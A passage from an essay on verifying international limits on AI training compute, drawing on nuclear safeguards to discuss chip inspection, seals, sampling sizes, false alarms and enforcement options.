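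Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China's reaction to talk of kill switches in the H20 showed that limits American companies build into chips for export face the same suspicion.

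### Baker's case for nuclear methods

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues in detail that inspection could work for chips. The study, which Baker did mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, covers agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on the American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest inspection system in wide use has had no known major failure. Weaker systems did fail, such as the IAEA's before the 1990s, which concentrated on sites that countries had declared and missed secret ones in Iraq and elsewhere.

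Baker notes that specialised chips are easier to track than algorithms or data, and that their supply chain is more concentrated than uranium's. A treaty could require these chips to contain a mechanism such as a tamper-evident log of their activity. Inspectors would then check that the chips were where their owners said and that nobody had altered them.

Owners would object to the cost and to the risk of espionage. Baker replies that governments overcame similar objections in the nuclear case. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based, and inspectors later counted warheads under soft covers that hid the design. The IAEA spent only about $150 million on checking all its members in 2022.

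To stop chips from disappearing before anyone registers them, inspectors could start at the factory, as they did under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked the lorries that left it, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* A missile is much easier to spot at a gate than a box of chips, so Baker also suggests monitoring the machines that make the chips and the factory's purchases of materials.

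Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing affordable, secure ways to check chips without revealing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they can later extend. Ansari's ratings suggest that in April 2026 there was still no way to check chips that met all these requirements.

The nuclear record is also less conclusive than "no known major failure" suggests. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from an inspected facility, and described the stronger IAEA system as nearly untested against secret weapons work. Inspections may have deterred cheating, or few governments may have wanted to cheat in that way.

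### What the critics get right

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that nuclear controls work because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. They see no equivalent in AI. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Klyman and Piliero accept in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, but they worry more about the spread of finished models, which governments can do very little to stop once a developer releases them openly.

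Because models can be copied, each failure of a limit is more serious. A state that separates 8 kilograms of plutonium has enough for one bomb and must repeat the work for the next, whereas a developer who trains one model in breach of a limit can have a thousand copies the same day. A limit on training therefore has to work before the run ends. Limits on chips still have some effect after that, because users need chips to run the copies, but a small model may need very few.

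Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, while one AI system can help design both medicines and neurotoxins. They overstate the contrast when they write that enriching uranium to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose, since research reactors ran on such fuel for decades. Still, their objection explains why the Arak approach is difficult to apply to chips. Medical isotopes and plutonium place different demands on a reactor, so engineers could cut Arak's plutonium output by about nine-tenths and keep most of the research. But a bank's AI model and an army's need the same matrix multiplications. Nvidia's H20 comes closest to Arak because it is weak at training models and good at running finished ones, but an army can use finished models too.

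The last objection is that AI capability is a matter of degree. Horowitz and Kahn point out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old one changes how other countries treat it. A slightly better model brings only a slightly larger advantage. Inspectors would therefore struggle to agree on how many missing chips correspond to 8 kilograms of plutonium.

But this difference also makes mistakes easier to tolerate. Eight kilograms of missing plutonium could be enough for a bomb, while 1,000 chips missing from a million might supply one extra medium-sized data centre. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting lead, which would make AI more like a nuclear weapon. MIRI's very low limits make sense only if such a lead is a serious possibility.

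### Why a nuclear seal can be weak

Nuclear inspectors do not rely on strong locks. They combine several checks, roughly as follows:

1. The operator of a facility keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA.
2. Inspectors count and measure the material. They check many containers quickly, in case someone has taken a lot from a few, and a random sample precisely, in case someone has taken a little from many.
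3. They close containers with seals whose individual features are hard to counterfeit, and install cameras, which they also protect against tampering.
4. On the next visit they examine the seals and the footage. If nobody has opened a container, the earlier measurement still holds.
5. If somebody has, they measure again and ask for an explanation.

Suitable cutters can get through a wire seal in seconds, which is acceptable because the seal only has to preserve the result of an earlier measurement. A thief still has to deal with the cameras and the material accounts, and then needs time to turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA bases the interval between inspections on that time, so inspections are usually one, three or twelve months apart, depending on the material.

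Ansari proposes holding chips to the same standard, which would require inspectors to examine them, cut some open and check a register for contradictions. This would work against someone who opens chips one at a time in a laboratory, but the attacks that spread most easily leave the case closed. Miners unlocked Nvidia's gaming cards with downloaded software, which would not have broken a seal on the card. Inspectors would therefore have to check a chip's firmware as well as its case. Attestation could help, but TEE.fail showed how cheaply an attacker can forge it on today's servers.

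Chips also leave less time to react. Suppose an owner unlocks 10,000 chips that each run at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second. They would pass MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about three days and the EU's 10^25 threshold in about 29. Inspectors who visit monthly might not find the broken seals until the run had ended. By then the owner would have a finished model, whereas a government that took spent fuel from a sealed store would still need one to three months to separate the plutonium.

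More frequent visits would help, but continuous electronic monitoring would help more. In a database covering 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international agencies used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of countries that inspected each other. They recommend remote monitoring as the main check on AI, with visits to investigate anomalies.

### How many chips to sample

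In the visit Baker describes, inspectors would choose chip identifiers at random from the owner's declaration, the operator would give them access to those chips, and they would check each one. If the owner has altered 1 per cent of the chips, a random sample of 300 finds at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). This meets the IAEA's goal of 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material. The sample needed is almost the same whether the owner has 100,000 chips or a million, because it depends on the share altered. If that share is f, a 95 per cent chance of detection takes a sample of roughly 3 ÷ f.

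The harder question is what number of altered chips would be dangerous. The table assumes that a country has declared a million chips.

| Altered chips that inspectors want to detect | Share of the stock | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | About 30 |
| 10,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Inspectors must also spread the sample across many servers, because AI chips often sit eight to a server and an owner might alter whole servers. A team that opened 38 servers and checked all 304 chips in them would in effect have a sample of only 38, and its chance of finding an altered chip would be about 32 per cent. It should check one chip in each of 300 servers, chosen from all the owner's sites.

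These figures assume that the test always detects an altered chip. If it detects only half of them, inspectors who sample 300 chips will find at least one altered chip 78 per cent of the time, and they need to sample about 600 to get back to 95 per cent. A good test would easily catch a firmware attack that unlocked every chip, since testing any one of them would reveal it.

The required sample would also grow quickly. Suppose the stock's total computing power doubles every ten months, as Epoch AI found for Nvidia chips, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a dangerous result to a third each year. The share of the stock that an evader needs would then fall by a factor of almost seven each year, so a sample of 300 would have to rise to about 2,100 after one year and 14,000 after two.

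Even 14,000 checks would be manageable. If each took half an hour (an invented figure), the total would be 7,000 hours, or about a year's work for four people. Recruiting inspectors could be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Sampling cannot detect chips that the owner has not declared. The IAEA had the same problem with secret nuclear sites, and Baker found that it learned of them mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. Stronger agreements since the 1990s allow it to follow up such tips almost anywhere in a country. Inspectors under a chip treaty would need similar powers, and tips would probably be more useful for finding large clusters than small ones.

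### What happens after a broken seal

Seals will also break at honest sites, because technicians repair servers and movers drop them. If one seal in a thousand breaks by accident, a sample of 300 has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one broken seal. Monthly inspections would then produce about three false alarms a year. A treaty that counted every broken seal as a violation would soon lose credibility.

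A larger second sample would usually settle the matter. Among 1,000 chips, inspectors would expect about one broken seal if the owner was honest and about eleven if the owner had also opened 1 per cent of the chips. The IAEA deals with anomalies in a similar way. It asks the country for an explanation, may repeat its measurements, and can request access to more places. If it still can't verify that the country is complying, it can report the case to the United Nations without proving that anyone is making a weapon. Baker writes that, in practice, the agency seems to keep such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence.

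After that, governments decide what to do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties, and the IAEA's own sanctions, such as withdrawing technical assistance, are weak. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that governments tend not to demand special inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally, and propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. That would remove one political obstacle, but governments would still have to agree on what to do if inspectors found a violation or the country turned them away.

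Chip suppliers could punish a violator by refusing to sell it new chips or repair its old ones. Chips age quickly, so this would hurt more each year if the violator could not buy elsewhere. It would come too late to stop a training run that takes three days or a month. Usage licences would allow a faster response, but an owner with 18-day licences might still have 36 days left, which is long enough for 10,000 chips to pass the EU threshold.
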